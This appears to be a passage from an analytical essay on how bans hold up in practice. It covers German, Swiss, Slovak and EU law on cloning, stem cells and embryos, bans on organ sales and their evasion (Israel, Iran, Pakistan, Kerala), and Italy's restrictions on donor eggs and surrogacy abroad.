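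None of these articles mentions cloning. Germany's ban is in section 6 of the *Embryo Protection Act*, an ordinary statute that the Bundestag passed in 1990 and that never uses the word "dignity". Section 6 sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for artificially causing an embryo to develop with the same genetic information as another embryo, fetus or person, living or dead, and for transferring such an embryo to a woman. Other sections forbid doctors to use donated eggs or help with surrogacy, but exempt the women involved from punishment.

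A majority in the Bundestag, the lower house, could vote to repeal the cloning ban at any time. Opponents of repeal would probably argue before the Federal Constitutional Court that the state's duty to protect dignity requires a ban. The court has never had to decide whether it does, and German lawyers could use the object formula to argue either side.

The history of German abortion law shows how much room judges have in interpreting Article 1. In 1975 the Court struck down a law that would have permitted abortion in the first twelve weeks, because the state had to protect unborn life. In 1993, with Article 1 unchanged, the Court reaffirmed this duty and still treated abortion as unlawful in principle. But it accepted that parliament could leave early abortions unpunished if the woman had received counselling.

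Germany protects the inviolability of dignity absolutely but leaves the rule against cloning to an ordinary statute. A *protected principle* such as dignity constrains later legislators only as far as judges think it applies to the case. Judges would have less to interpret if the ban itself were a *protected rule*, because such a rule names the forbidden act.

The statute is also dated. It defines an embryo mainly as a fertilised egg, and similar wording caused trouble in Britain. A defence lawyer might also argue that a clone's mitochondrial genes make its "genetic information" different from the original's. Pattinson and Caulfield nevertheless classed Germany as banning cloning for both reproduction and research. State health ministers later asked the Deutscher Ethikrat, the national ethics council, about newer methods because they worried that German law might not clearly forbid using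 them to clone people. According to Omnilex's *Gesetz zum Schutz von Embryonen* (1990), the Act was last amended in November 2011. A ban and its gaps can both last a long time because hardly anyone is trying to break the ban.

### The stem cell cut-off date

The 1990 Act barred German scientists from taking embryos apart to obtain stem cells, but did not ban imports of cells obtained abroad. In April 2002 a large majority of the Bundestag voted to ban imports, with exceptions for research. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Stammzellgesetz* (2002), the official text of the Stem Cell Act, bases the law on the state's duty to protect dignity and life and to guarantee freedom of research.

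The legislators used a cutoff date to reconcile these conflicting aims. Laboratories could import only cells obtained lawfully in the country of origin before 1 January 2002 (Bundestag, 2008). Because that date had already passed when legislators adopted the Act, German demand could not cause anyone abroad to destroy another embryo.

By 2008 researchers were complaining that the permitted cells were old and that many had grown in contact with animal cells. The Bundestag voted 346 to 228 to move the cutoff date to 1 May 2007, which loosened the rule without changing the dignity clause it applied. Supporters presented this as a one-time adjustment, and the new date was also in the past, so the original reasoning still formally held. But anyone deriving stem cells abroad could now suspect that Germany would move the date again and that German researchers would become customers.

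The date has not moved since, although pressure for change has continued. Bettina Stark-Watzinger, a former research minister, wanted to revise the rules on embryos and stem cells, which her ministry called out of date in a paper reported in *Ministerin will mehr Forschung an Embryonen und Stammzellen*. In July 2026 Germany's main research organisations, the Allianz der Wissenschaftsorganisationen, registered a lobbying campaign titled *Modernisierung der Regelungen für embryonale Stammzellforschung* (2026). They complain that scientists in almost every other European country have more freedom, and that the cells Germans may import are often obsolete.

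Other parts of the Embryo Protection Act are in dispute too. *Brosius-Gersdorf für Legalisierung von Eizellspenden* (2026) reports that the law professor Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf has called for egg donation to be legalised, on the ground that sperm donation has always been legal. Reproductive cloning has no comparable lobby for legalisation. Some legislators want stricter rules on surrogacy. *Gesetzentwurf zum Verbot von Leihmutterschaften* (Hausding, 2026) describes a bill, scheduled for its first reading on 12 November, that would forbid people to use a surrogate in Germany or abroad.

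An ordinary statute has thus kept German stem cell research tightly restricted for 24 years, even though respected institutions want the restrictions relaxed. The statute is not part of the constitution, so constitutional rank cannot directly explain why it has lasted. *Once Set in Stone?* (2026), a working paper, offers path dependence as an explanation, meaning that earlier decisions tend to shape later ones. It builds on an earlier finding that Germany is unusually restrictive by European standards, and tests whether politicians debating embryo testing in 2011 reused the moral arguments of 2002. Article 1 may well contribute by giving those arguments a respected source. Reprogrammed cells gave laboratories a legal alternative, which must also have made the restrictions easier to bear.

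### Rules in constitutions: Switzerland and Slovakia

Switzerland has put the rule itself in its constitution. Article 119 requires the federal government to legislate on human reproductive and genetic material in a way that protects dignity, privacy and the family. It also sets limits on what that legislation may allow:

- All forms of cloning are unlawful, and so is interfering with the genes of human reproductive cells or embryos.
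- Doctors may use assisted reproduction only to overcome infertility or avoid passing on a serious illness. They may not use it for research or to give a child chosen characteristics.
- Embryo donation and all forms of surrogacy are unlawful.
- Nobody may trade in human reproductive material or in products made from embryos.

Changing these constitutional provisions requires a majority of voters nationally and in most of the cantons, Switzerland's states. The constitution sets no prison sentences, so Switzerland also needs ordinary laws to set penalties. Pattinson and Caulfield list a federal law of December 1998 that prohibits cloning for both reproduction and research.

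Until 2015, Article 119 allowed doctors to create only as many embryos as they could transfer to the woman immediately. This made it impractical to test embryos for inherited disease, because testing takes time and is useful only if there are several embryos to choose from. On 14 June 2015, about 62 percent of voters approved a new wording, which allows as many embryos as the treatment requires. Opponents then collected enough signatures to force a second referendum, on the law that legalised embryo testing, but lost it in June 2016 by a similar margin.

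Parliament drafted an amendment just wide enough to allow the treatment that patients wanted, and left the clauses on cloning, genetic modification, embryo donation and surrogacy unchanged. It could do this because Article 119 is so detailed. If the article had contained only a general duty to protect dignity, supporters of embryo testing might not have needed a constitutional vote, but judges or legislators could also have extended the exception to other techniques without one.

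Switzerland forbids egg donation only by statute. In January 2025 the government announced that it wanted to legalise it, but did not propose to legalise surrogacy, which would have required another constitutional vote. Legal rank may have influenced that choice, but surrogacy is also more controversial, so the comparison cannot show how much legal rank mattered. Research on embryos is also under review, and *Befragung und Review zur Stammzellenforschung* (Mergele, Reichmuth and Schäfer, 2025) reports a survey of scientists on the subject, conducted for the federal health office.

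On 26 September 2025 Slovakia's parliament approved a constitutional amendment that bans surrogacy by forbidding any agreement to bear a child for someone else. It also recognises only two sexes and asserts national authority over cultural and ethical questions. The amendment received 90 of 150 possible votes, exactly the three-fifths required.

Slovakia does not hold a referendum on such amendments, so another coalition with 90 seats could remove the ban in the same way. In Switzerland, repeal would also have to win a public vote. Under Slovak family law, the woman who gives birth was already the child's mother and contracts to the contrary were invalid, so the amendment has probably changed little conduct so far. Its main effect is to stop a future government with a narrow majority from legalising surrogacy by itself.

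### European treaties and the EU Charter

The Oviedo Convention and its cloning protocol bind only the states that ratified them. When Langlois counted, fewer than half of the Council of Europe's members had ratified the protocol. Germany never signed the convention, partly because critics there thought it gave too little protection to patients who cannot consent to research. Britain stayed out too, partly because the convention forbids creating embryos for research, which British law allows. Both countries already banned reproductive cloning, so their absence is little evidence of opposition to a ban. But it does show that when a popular rule is part of a long treaty, states that support the rule may stay out because they object to something else in the treaty.

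A treaty is useful to a country that has not legislated. Pattinson and Caulfield found that in 2004 Portugal had no cloning statute of its own but had ratified the convention. For a country that already has a ban, a treaty adds an international obligation that a new government must openly renounce before it can lawfully repeal the ban. Enforcement is weak, however. The European Court of Human Rights can give advisory opinions on the convention, but individuals cannot bring complaints there under it.

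The protocol also lets each state decide what "human being" means. This was its most disputed term, and leaving it open allowed the states to agree on the text. When the Netherlands signed, it declared that it understood the term to cover only people who have been born, so a cloned baby would count but a cloned embryo in a Dutch laboratory would not.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights opens, like the Basic Law, by declaring dignity inviolable. Article 3 gives everyone a right to physical and mental integrity, which in medicine and biology requires informed consent and prohibits eugenic practices, reproductive cloning, and making the human body a source of financial gain. The Charter has been legally binding since 2009, but only on EU institutions and on member states when they are carrying out EU law. The EU therefore could not fund a project to clone a child, but the Charter alone would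 not make it a crime for a private clinic to attempt this in a country without a cloning law.

### Two patent rulings on the human embryo

The EU's Biotechnology Directive of 1998 rules out patents on processes for cloning human beings or changing the genes they pass on, and on "uses of human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes". It does not define "embryo".

Oliver Brüstle, a German neuroscientist, held a patent on nerve cells made from embryonic stem cells. Greenpeace challenged it, and the German courts asked the European Court of Justice what the directive meant. In October 2011 the Court defined "embryo" broadly. The definition covered fertilised eggs, as well as unfertilised eggs that had received the nucleus of a body cell or had been stimulated to divide without sperm, because each could begin to develop into a human being. The judges reasoned that EU legislators had wanted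 to exclude patents wherever they might affect respect for human dignity. The Court also ruled out patents on inventions that depended on destroying an embryo, even if someone else had destroyed it long before.

International Stem Cell, an American company, applied for British patents on cells from eggs that had been stimulated to divide without sperm. It argued that such eggs can never become a child. In December 2014 the Court agreed that an egg must have the "inherent capacity of developing into a human being" to count as an embryo. Starting to divide was not enough. The Court left national courts to judge that capacity by current science.

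The Court had narrowed the definition within three years because it had learned more about what those eggs could do. The directive had not changed, and the Court had not retreated from the principle of dignity. This might reassure scientists, but it also shows that a broad principle may not preserve a particular prohibition. The definition could also widen again under the new test. If researchers found a way to turn a stimulated egg into a baby, the same eggs would count as embryos in law.

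Both rulings concerned only patents. A scientist who cannot patent a method may still use it and sell the results wherever national law permits, but investors have less reason to pay for the work. Denying patents can therefore discourage an activity in an expensive field without criminalising it, though it would do less to deter a company that keeps its methods secret.

### How much legal rank contributed

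The cloning bans have lasted mostly for lack of demand. The clearest evidence comes from comparing the prohibitions on cloning and embryo testing in Germany's Embryo Protection Act, which had the same legal rank. Patients were asking for embryo testing but not for cloning. The Act has kept its section on cloning since 1990, but in 2011, after a court had acquitted a doctor who tested embryos, the Bundestag added a section permitting testing in cases of serious inherited disease. Lexmea's *Embryonenschutzgesetz* lists both sections in the current Act.

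The same thing happened in Switzerland's constitution, where voters loosened the clause that hindered embryo testing and left the cloning clause alone. Israel's ban has the weakest legal protection of all, yet it has lasted more than a quarter of a century and become broader. This suggests that legal rank is not the main reason these bans last.

Whether a ban is in the constitution or an ordinary statute still affects how it can be changed. The Swiss needed a public campaign and a national vote to permit a few more embryos, whereas the Germans moved their stem cell cutoff date with one parliamentary vote. Judges can also strike down an ordinary statute for violating constitutional rights, as Italy's did with the ban on donor eggs in its Law 40. A ban written into the constitution is much less exposed to that kind of challenge.

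Entrenchment probably matters most when supporters of repeal could win an ordinary vote but not the larger majority that entrenchment requires. Cloning has never had that much support anywhere. Swiss surrogacy is a better test, because some couples badly want it and the constitution forbids it by name. The clause remains in force, but it cannot stop those couples from looking for a surrogate abroad.

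## Enforcing a ban against strong demand: the sale of human organs

Hardly anyone wants to clone a person, so governments have rarely had to enforce the cloning bans. Bans on selling kidneys are a much harder test of enforcement. A healthy person has two kidneys and can live with one, a transplant is the preferred treatment for kidney failure, and many patients die before they get one. Yet almost every country forbids selling a kidney. *Paying for Kidneys?* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2019) names Iran as the only exception.

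About 94,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney (California Insider, *Kidney transplants drop amid increased organ donation oversight*). American surgeons performed a record 49,065 transplants of all organs in 2025 (RT Magazine, *Cedars-Sinai achieves record lung transplants in 2025*). France also set a record that year, but 966 patients died on its waiting list (Agence de la biomédecine, *6,148 organ transplants by 2025*). In poorer countries, many patients never join a list. *Popular repugnance contrasts with legal bans on controversial markets* (Roth and Wang, 2020) cites an estimate that 2 to 7 million people a year die because they cannot pay for dialysis or a transplant.

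### Why governments forbid payment

The US National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 bans transferring an organ for transplant in return for "valuable consideration". Under a 2002 Council of Europe protocol, the human body and its parts must not "give rise to financial gain". Both allow donors to recover their expenses and lost earnings.

The economist Alvin Roth, who helped design kidney exchange programmes, sorts the objections to paying for organs in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007). One is that a price violates human dignity by turning part of a person into an object. Pope John Paul II told transplant surgeons in 2000 that trading in organs violates "the dignity of the human person". Another is that money puts pressure on poor people, who may agree to an operation they would otherwise refuse. Some critics also fear that a legal market would lead lenders to accept kidneys as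 collateral, or welfare offices to expect claimants to sell one. Others worry that payment would discourage people from donating for free, including families who donate a dead relative's heart and liver as well as kidneys.

The ban therefore rests partly on dignity and partly on risk. Good regulation might prevent exploitation, and a trial could show whether payment reduces unpaid donation, but neither would satisfy someone who shares the Pope's objection.

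International bodies have mostly supported the ban. Roth quotes two opponents of payment who say the World Health Organization and the main transplant societies oppose even a regulated market. In 2008 the Istanbul Declaration supported prohibiting organ trafficking and transplant tourism, meaning travel abroad for a transplant, often of a kidney the patient has bought.

### How an illegal transplant works

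Two investigations in 2026 show how the organ trade gets around the law. *Organ trade network busted* (Mughal, 2026) describes one in Islamabad, and *Keralam organ trafficking racket operated under guise of medical tourism firm* (The Hitavada, 2026) describes one in the Indian state of Kerala. Both accounts rely on investigators' allegations, and neither reports a conviction.

1. *A broker finds a seller.* In Kerala, agents for a medical tourism company allegedly looked for people in financial trouble.
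2. *The broker sets two prices.* The patient in Islamabad allegedly paid 3 million rupees. The seller was to get 340,000, or 11 percent, and three agents were to share 60,000. In Kerala, sellers allegedly received 500,000 to 1.5 million Indian rupees, while patients paid 2 million to 3.5 million or more.
3. *Someone forges a relationship or a motive.* Pakistani hospitals could run the tissue tests only for approved close relatives, so the network allegedly submitted the seller's samples under a relative's name. The Kerala network allegedly forged police certificates stating that the donor was acting out of altruism, along with identity cards and letters from politicians.
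4. *A surgical team does the transplant.* The Kerala operations allegedly took place in major hospitals, after the network had submitted documents to the district committee that approves donations. The Islamabad network allegedly operated in private houses, without the required medical qualifications.
5. *The patient gets aftercare.* In Islamabad, a hospital technician allegedly arranged dialysis, and the network moved patients to another hospital if their condition got worse.

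If the allegations are true, the rules in Islamabad were strict enough to keep the surgery out of ordinary hospitals, but this made it more dangerous. In Kerala, forged papers got sellers into proper hospitals, and investigators still have to establish who at the hospitals knew. In July they summoned doctors as well as hospital owners, according to the newspaper Madhyamam.

Pakistan has had its transplant law since 2010, but police are still making arrests. *Illegal kidney transplant racket* (Hafeez, 2026) reports that police held four people, including a doctor, in Kasur and Lahore in June. The Islamabad raid in October led to five arrests, and *Another suspect held in kidney racket* (The Express Tribune, 2026) records one more by the same agency in November. Investigators also froze two houses worth 87.5 million rupees, about as much as 29 patients would have paid at the alleged price.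 With profits that large, new brokers have good reason to replace the ones in custody.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of the illegal trade, because the buyer, the seller and the surgeon all have reasons to hide it. Arrest figures cover only the networks that police find, and a rise in arrests can mean either more crime or better policing. Counts of patients who go abroad for a transplant include lawful operations and leave out sales at home. They are most useful for following one country over time, as researchers have done in Israel.

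### Iran's legal payments

Iran allows living donors to receive money. Roth cites Ghods and Savaj, who think the Iranian system has reduced the pressure on patients' relatives to donate. This is a fair point against the ban, since a brother who is the only possible donor may find it very hard to refuse, even if no one offers him money. But paying donors may only move the pressure from the patient's family to strangers who need cash. To judge whether that is an improvement, we would need to know how the sellers fare years later, as well as how many patients get a kidney.

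### How Israel cut transplant tourism

Israel used to help its citizens buy kidneys abroad. The authorities tolerated the practice because organs were scarce, and they let the health funds, which insure the population, reimburse patients for commercial transplants (Berzon 2018, *Israel's 2008 Organ Transplant Law*). The surgeon Jacob Lavee wrote in Ynet's *Saving lives locally* that Israelis were the only transplant tourists who got almost all their costs back.

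Since the *Israel Transplant Law* (2008), Israeli insurers have been allowed to pay for a transplant abroad only if the operation is legal in the host country and nobody has broken the Israeli rules against buying organs. Anyone who brokers a sale can go to prison for three years, even if the surgery takes place in another country. So can anyone who removes or transplants an organ without official approval.

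The law also made it easier to donate within the country. The state compensates living donors for lost income and pays towards insurance, psychological care and convalescence. People who register as donors, or whose close relatives do, get some priority if they need an organ. Before a stranger can donate, a five-member board that includes a psychologist, a social worker and a lawyer must interview the donor and the recipient and conclude that no money is involved.

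The figures below come from *Effect of a legal initiative on deceased- and living-donor kidney transplantation* (Ashkenazi, Rahamimov and colleagues, 2013) and *Emergence of an Israel faith-based community organization facilitating live donor kidney transplantation* (Wasser, Boner and colleagues, 2018).

| Measure | Around the time of the law | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney transplants abroad, median per year | 143 (2006–2008) | Under 45 (2009–2011) |
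| Living-donor kidney transplants in Israel | Median of 56 per year (2006–2008) | Median of 78 per year (2009–2011); 222 in 2016 |
| Patients waiting for a kidney | 540 (2008) | 733 (2011); 847 (2017) |

Tablet reports that by 2013 transplants abroad had fallen to a quarter of their 2007 peak, and that most of those remaining were lawful, because many countries allocate some organs to foreigners. The courts also supported the insurers. *The Science and Social Necessity of Deceased Organ Donation* mentions a ruling that dismissed a lawsuit against the Phoenix Insurance Company, which had refused to pay for a transplant in Kosovo.

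This compares one country before and after a law, and the Istanbul Declaration came out in the same year, so some of the fall may have had other causes. But the fall was large and quick, and the reason is easy to see, since most patients cannot afford an operation abroad without reimbursement.

This success harmed patients at first. About 100 fewer Israelis a year had transplants abroad, while living donors at home supplied only 22 more kidneys a year. The waiting list grew by more than a third between 2008 and 2011, which Wasser and colleagues attribute to the fall in foreign transplants.

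Living donation later more than made up the loss, but only partly because of the law. Matnat Chaim, a religious charity founded in 2009, recruits donors, mostly Orthodox Jews who see saving a life as a religious duty. It arranged 32 of the 117 living-donor transplants in 2011. The other 85 were still well above the old median of 56, which suggests that the law, which gave donors better terms, also helped. After 2013, nearly all the growth came through the charity. By 2025 Israel was performing 313 such transplants a year, according to Ynet's *For the first time in five years, Israel’s organ transplant waiting list*. A country that copied the law but had no similar charity could not count on the same growth.

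### What people object to

Roth calls a transaction repugnant if some people want to take part in it and others think nobody should be allowed to. He argues that repugnance limits markets as firmly as technology does, but that economists tend to treat it as a mistake they can correct by explaining the benefits clearly. Payment often causes the repugnance. For example, people admire someone who gives away a kidney but recoil if the same person sells one.

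Kidney exchange gets around this. If a woman wants to give her husband a kidney but their blood types don't match, the couple can swap with another couple who have the same problem. Nobody pays for an organ, though each donor gets something in return. In 2007 Congress exempted these swaps from the 1984 Act, and the House vote was 422 to 0. Israel's law also exempts them.

Roth and Wang tested whether laws follow public opinion by surveying at least 500 people each in Germany, Spain, the Philippines and the United States. One scenario was an international kidney exchange between a couple in a rich country and a Filipino couple who could not afford a transplant. At least three-quarters of respondents would have allowed it, both in countries where it was legal and in those where it was not, such as Germany, which effectively bans kidney exchange. Opponents did not hold their views more strongly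 than supporters. Roth and Wang suspect that professional or religious groups shape these laws while most people pay little attention. They did not ask about selling kidneys, and nobody in the exchange scenario made any money, so their results are better evidence of how such bans get passed than of whether the public wants a ban on organ sales.

In late 2017, Elias and colleagues surveyed 2,666 American residents, chosen to match the population by age, sex, race and education, about paying organ donors. Each person considered one of eight payment systems, which differed in the amount ($30,000 or $100,000), the form (cash or a benefit such as tuition vouchers) and the payer (a public agency or the patient). Respondents then chose between that system and the current ban five times, each time assuming a different effect on the supply of transplants, from no increase to enough for everyone.

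On average 57 percent supported payment even if it produced no extra transplants, and about 70 percent supported it if it met the whole need for transplants. The amount and form of the payment made little difference, but support was about 15 percentage points lower when the patient paid. To offset that drop, a system would have had to increase transplants by about 57 percentage points.

| Response to paying donors | Share of respondents |
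|---|---|
| In favour, however many transplants it produced | 46 percent |
| Opposed, however many transplants it produced | 21 percent |
| Opposed at first, but in favour if it produced enough transplants | 18 percent |
| In favour at first, but opposed at higher numbers of transplants | 4.5 percent |

The researchers also tested whether people would give up money for their views. They offered respondents an extra dollar for permission to donate a dollar to a foundation that supports compensating organ donors. Only 21 percent of the firm opponents agreed, compared with 43 percent of everyone else. The opponents were evidently sincere, but fewer than half of the others agreed, which suggests that many people had other reasons to refuse.

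The firm opponents, about a fifth of the sample, come closest to a dignity-based position, since no number of saved lives changed their answer. A much larger group disliked the idea of patients paying, mainly because they thought it unfair that kidneys would go to people with money. That objection is to a market in which patients pay, and a public buyer could meet it. A working paper by Hild and Schmidhäuser similarly finds that people may resist such markets less if buyers and sellers are more equal in wealth.

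If these results are right, the American ban has lasted four decades without majority support for its strictest form. But the respondents answered online, just after reading a fairly long explanation of the kidney shortage. In a real campaign, opponents would have shown voters the people who sell their kidneys.

### The case for payment, and the American tax credit

The philosopher Janet Radcliffe-Richards and her co-authors defended payment for organs in 1998, arguing that "feelings of repugnance among the rich and healthy" cannot justify taking away the only hope of the destitute and the dying. Supporters of payment might add that society already lets poor people do dangerous jobs for wages, and that the medical risk of giving a kidney is small. Wasser and colleagues cite a study that put the added risk of kidney failure at 27 in 10,000 over 15 years. The economists Gary Becker and Julio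 Elias calculated that payments of $15,000 to $30,000 would clear the American waiting list within a few years.

Critics usually reply that a poor person's consent to such an offer is not really free. When a group of doctors suggested a benefits package that included $5,000 for pain and suffering, one critic, Fox, answered that this sum would matter little to the head of a large company but was several months' pay for someone on the minimum wage. The anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes, who studied the black market, found that kidneys generally move from poor people to richer ones and from women to men.

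Defenders of payment can fairly say that she was describing an illegal trade, and that a legal one could screen sellers and look after them. Roth raises a harder problem for them, which is that most arguments for letting adults sell a kidney would also apply to an eye or an arm if the price were high enough. Anyone who would allow kidney sales but not these needs to justify the limit with something more than the seller's consent.

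A bill in Congress is designed to avoid most of these objections. U.S. Congress' *End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025) would give a tax credit to living donors whose kidneys go to strangers. According to BillTrack50, the credit would be $10,000 a year for five years, for donations made after 31 December 2026. It is refundable, so donors who owe little tax would still get the money. Taxpayers would pay instead of patients, as Americans preferred in the 2017 survey. Spreading the money over five years would also make the offer less tempting to someone with an urgent debt. The bill would still not satisfy Fox, because the total is ten times the sum Fox objected to.

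The sponsors of an earlier version of the bill expected it to save up to 100,000 lives and $10 billion to $37 billion, according to DocWire News' *End Kidney Deaths Act introduced in Congress*. The Niskanen Center's *Saving lives and money by incentivizing living organ donation* also supports the bill. These figures are advocates' forecasts, and nobody has tried a payment of this size in the United States. LegiScan's *End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025) lists 30 Democratic and 18 Republican sponsors but no action since the House referred the bill to committee in April 2025. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

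### Where the ban could be enforced

Israel's ban on organ sales has held since 2008 and stopped purchases that patients had been making every year. In Pakistan and Kerala, if the allegations are accurate, evasion has weakened the ban. In the United States, the ban has at least prevented an open market that many patients would have used.

Insurers were the most effective point of control because Israel had only a few of them, they kept records, and they did not want to break the law for a customer. This worked because insurers had been paying for the trade, so it would not stop a buyer in Islamabad who pays the 3 million rupees himself.

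Hospitals and surgeons are important to enforcement in every country, because a transplant needs laboratory tests, an operating theatre, several trained people and years of aftercare. Proposals to limit AI by controlling specialised chips depend on a similar bottleneck. Surgeons also risk losing their licences if they break the ban. Enforcement is weaker when hospitals rely on paperwork, for example by accepting an altruism certificate without calling the police station named on it. Israel's boards must see the donor and the patient in person, and may question them separately. In 2016 the national committee turned down 12 donors whom transplant centres had already accepted.

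Sellers are the wrong people to punish. A broker can replace a seller with another person in debt far more easily than he can replace a trained surgeon. Sellers get a small share of the money, and punishing them makes little sense in a law that is supposed to protect them from exploitation. They also know who recruited them and where the operation took place, but they are unlikely to tell the police if it means going to prison. Israel forbids people to sell their own kidneys, but sets no criminal penalty for sellers or for patients who pay for their own transplant. Its law changed too much at once to prove that this leniency helped, but the results do show that a government can cut the trade sharply without jailing sellers or patients.

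Roth thinks bans fail most often when the people involved do not see themselves as victims (Stanford University, 2026). Hired killing and drug dealing both carry heavy sentences, but only the drug trade is widespread. *Forbidden Transactions and Black Markets* models this mathematically. In this model, even mild penalties can end a trade if enough people disapprove of it and are willing to punish it. Otherwise, the trade becomes exponentially harder to eliminate the larger it grows and the longer it survives. On this account, Israel benefited from acting while most of its trade still ran through a few insurers, whereas Pakistan now has to break up networks that can operate from a rented house.

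## When people go abroad: surrogacy and donor eggs

Israel could cut organ tourism because insurers were paying for it. Fertility patients mostly pay for their own treatment, and many Europeans can reach a country with looser rules in a few hours. Doctors call going abroad for fertility treatment cross-border reproductive care. Some patients travel for ordinary in vitro fertilisation, but many go for something their own country forbids, such as donor eggs or surrogacy.

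### A ban as a price rise

When a country forbids a treatment that its neighbours allow, its citizens can still get it abroad at a higher price. They pay the foreign clinic's fee plus the cost of flights, time off work and perhaps a lawyer. The ban stops only people who would have paid for the treatment at home but cannot or will not pay more to get it abroad.

The number of people who go abroad depends on which other countries are open to them. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Europa*, a news agency report from November 2026, puts the cost of surrogacy at $100,000 to $200,000 in the United States and $45,000 to $80,000 in Georgia and Armenia. If the cheaper countries closed, a couple with $80,000 could no longer afford surrogacy, while a couple with $200,000 could still go to the United States. Changes in other countries' rules can therefore make a national ban stricter or looser in practice.

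Cost also keeps some people from travelling for simpler treatments. *Cross-border reproductive healthcare attitudes and behaviours among women living in Florence, Italy* describes 2018 interviews with 30 women, none of whom had gone abroad for care. They thought Italy's restrictions pushed women to other countries, and they said the cost of the journey was a problem.

### How many people travel

The best-known figures come from *Cross border reproductive care in six European countries* (2010), for which Shenfield, de Mouzon and colleagues asked 46 clinics in Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Slovenia, Spain and Switzerland to give every foreign patient a questionnaire for one month. Patients returned 1,230 questionnaires. Nearly a third of these patients came from Italy, and about 71 percent of the Italians said they had travelled for legal reasons. The same reason was given by 80 percent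 of the Germans and 72 percent of the Norwegians, whose countries both banned egg donation at the time.

From these forms the researchers estimated at least 24,000 to 30,000 treatment cycles a year, involving 11,000 to 14,000 patients. ESHRE (2019), a presentation from the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology, lists some of the assumptions, including two cycles for each patient having in vitro fertilisation and three for each having insemination. The clinics had volunteered, one month may not represent a year, and the survey missed anyone who went to a country outside the six. The estimate is good enough to show that thousands of people were travelling, but not whether the number was rising or falling.

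Newer data come from national registries. *ART in Europe, 2019* reports 33,003 cross-border cycles in 13 countries, 53 percent of them with donor eggs. *ART in Europe, 2018* reported 21,792 in 12 countries, up from 16,733 in 2017. Some of the rise must come from changes in which countries supplied data, since the Czech Republic, a popular destination, appears in the 2019 figures but not in those for 2018.

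In the 2019 data, 43 percent of patients had gone abroad for cheaper treatment and 30 percent because they thought treatment at home was poor. Only 14 percent said the treatment was illegal at home. This is far below the share among Italians and Germans in the earlier survey, but the registries cover patients from everywhere, and their information on home countries is too incomplete to separate patients by country. The figures suggest that many people would travel even without bans.

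### Italy's ban on donor eggs and sperm

Italy's Law 40 of 2004 was one of the strictest fertility laws in Europe. It allowed treatment only for infertile heterosexual couples, banned donor eggs and sperm, and made surrogacy a crime. Opponents forced a referendum in June 2005 on parts of the law, including the donor ban. According to *The New Italian Guidelines for Assisted Reproduction Technologies (ART)*, fewer than half of voters took part, so the result did not count and the law stayed in force.

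For the next nine years, an Italian woman who could not produce eggs had to go abroad or give up on pregnancy. The Italians in the 2010 survey travelled while this law was in force. The Constitutional Court struck down the donor ban in judgment 162 of 2014. The judges held that the decision to become a parent is part of a person's basic freedom, and that an absolute ban went further than needed to protect the child.

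The judges also found it intolerable that wealth had become a condition for exercising a fundamental right. Couples with money could use a donor to have a child abroad, and Italian law recognised them as the parents when they came home. The ban therefore stopped only couples who could not afford the trip. Foreign clinics had let patients get around the ban, and the resulting inequality gave the judges a reason to strike it down.

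The ruling helped only couples who were already eligible for treatment under Law 40. Single women and same-sex couples still could not use Italian clinics, so they had to keep going abroad.

### Surrogacy abroad before 2024

The ruling left the ban on surrogacy in place, with a penalty of three months to two years in prison and a fine of €600,000 to €1 million. But the ban did not cover surrogacy abroad. According to a memorandum submitted to the Camera dei deputati (2023), Italy's lower house, Italian courts would punish only people who had carried out at least part of the offence in Italy, and neither preparing for the trip nor registering the child afterwards counted.

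Prosecutors tried another charge, falsifying a child's civil status. In 2011 a couple from Varese had twins through a surrogate in Ukraine, where surrogacy is legal, and registered them at the Italian embassy in Kyiv as their own. Consular officials reported the couple (Tribunale di Varese, 2014). The court acquitted them in 2014, relying on two European human rights rulings from that summer that put the child's protection first, according to VareseNews (2014).

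A couple tried in Bergamo faced five to fifteen years in prison on the same charge. The prosecution later asked to replace it with a surrogacy charge, but the court acquitted them of everything, according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2016). Blitz Quotidiano's *Fecondazione utero in affitto condannati genitori di Cremona* describes the conviction of another couple, who had paid a Kyiv clinic about €30,000. Their lawyer said they had acted in good faith and would appeal.

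### The 2024 law

On 16 October 2024 the Italian Senate gave final approval to a law that closed this gap. It adds one sentence to Law 40, under which an Italian citizen who commits the offence of surrogacy abroad "is punished according to Italian law". This applies even in countries where surrogacy is legal. The law took effect on 3 December 2024.

Supporters of Italy's ban on citizens using surrogacy abroad defended it on grounds of dignity. The Constitutional Court had already written in 2017 that surrogacy intolerably offends the dignity of women, a phrase Ghezzi (2025) uses as the subtitle of *Riflessioni a margine della maternità surrogata*. The families minister, Eugenia Roccella, told journalists that "people are not objects, children cannot be bought", according to Fortune's *Italy outlaws surrogacy for citizens abroad* (2024).

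Italian politicians call surrogacy a "universal crime", but this is misleading. Under true universal jurisdiction, which covers crimes such as genocide and torture, a state can try anyone for an act committed anywhere. The Italian law covers only Italian citizens. Re (2025), in *Perseguibilità all'estero del reato di surrogazione di maternità*, a briefing for an association that opposes the law, argues that there is no international agreement that surrogacy belongs among such crimes. Re makes three other legal objections:

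- Most Italian scholars think the state may punish an act abroad only if it is also a crime in the country where it happened.
- Law 40 never defines surrogacy. Lawyers disagree about whether the offence is complete when the parties sign a contract, when a doctor transfers the embryo or when the surrogate hands over the child. They also disagree about whether it includes unpaid surrogacy.
- The law punishes "anyone" involved, which could include the surrogate whom it is meant to protect.

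Collecting evidence is also difficult. Within the European Union, one country's courts can order evidence from another, but the second country may refuse if the act is legal there, unless the offence is on a list of 32. Ukraine, Georgia and the United States are not part of that system.

The fine's effect depends on the chance of having to pay it. If one couple in a hundred were convicted, the minimum fine of €600,000 would add an average of €6,000 to the cost of surrogacy, much less than the difference in price between Georgia and America. Even that risk would deter many couples, because the fine would ruin them and a prison sentence could separate them from the child.

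Italy's surrogacy law seems to have led to no convictions in its first two years. ANSA's *Over 50 couples to appeal agst surrogacy universal crime* (2024) reported that more than 50 couples planned to challenge it. The Constitutional Court has not yet decided whether Italy may punish its citizens for something that was legal where they did it.

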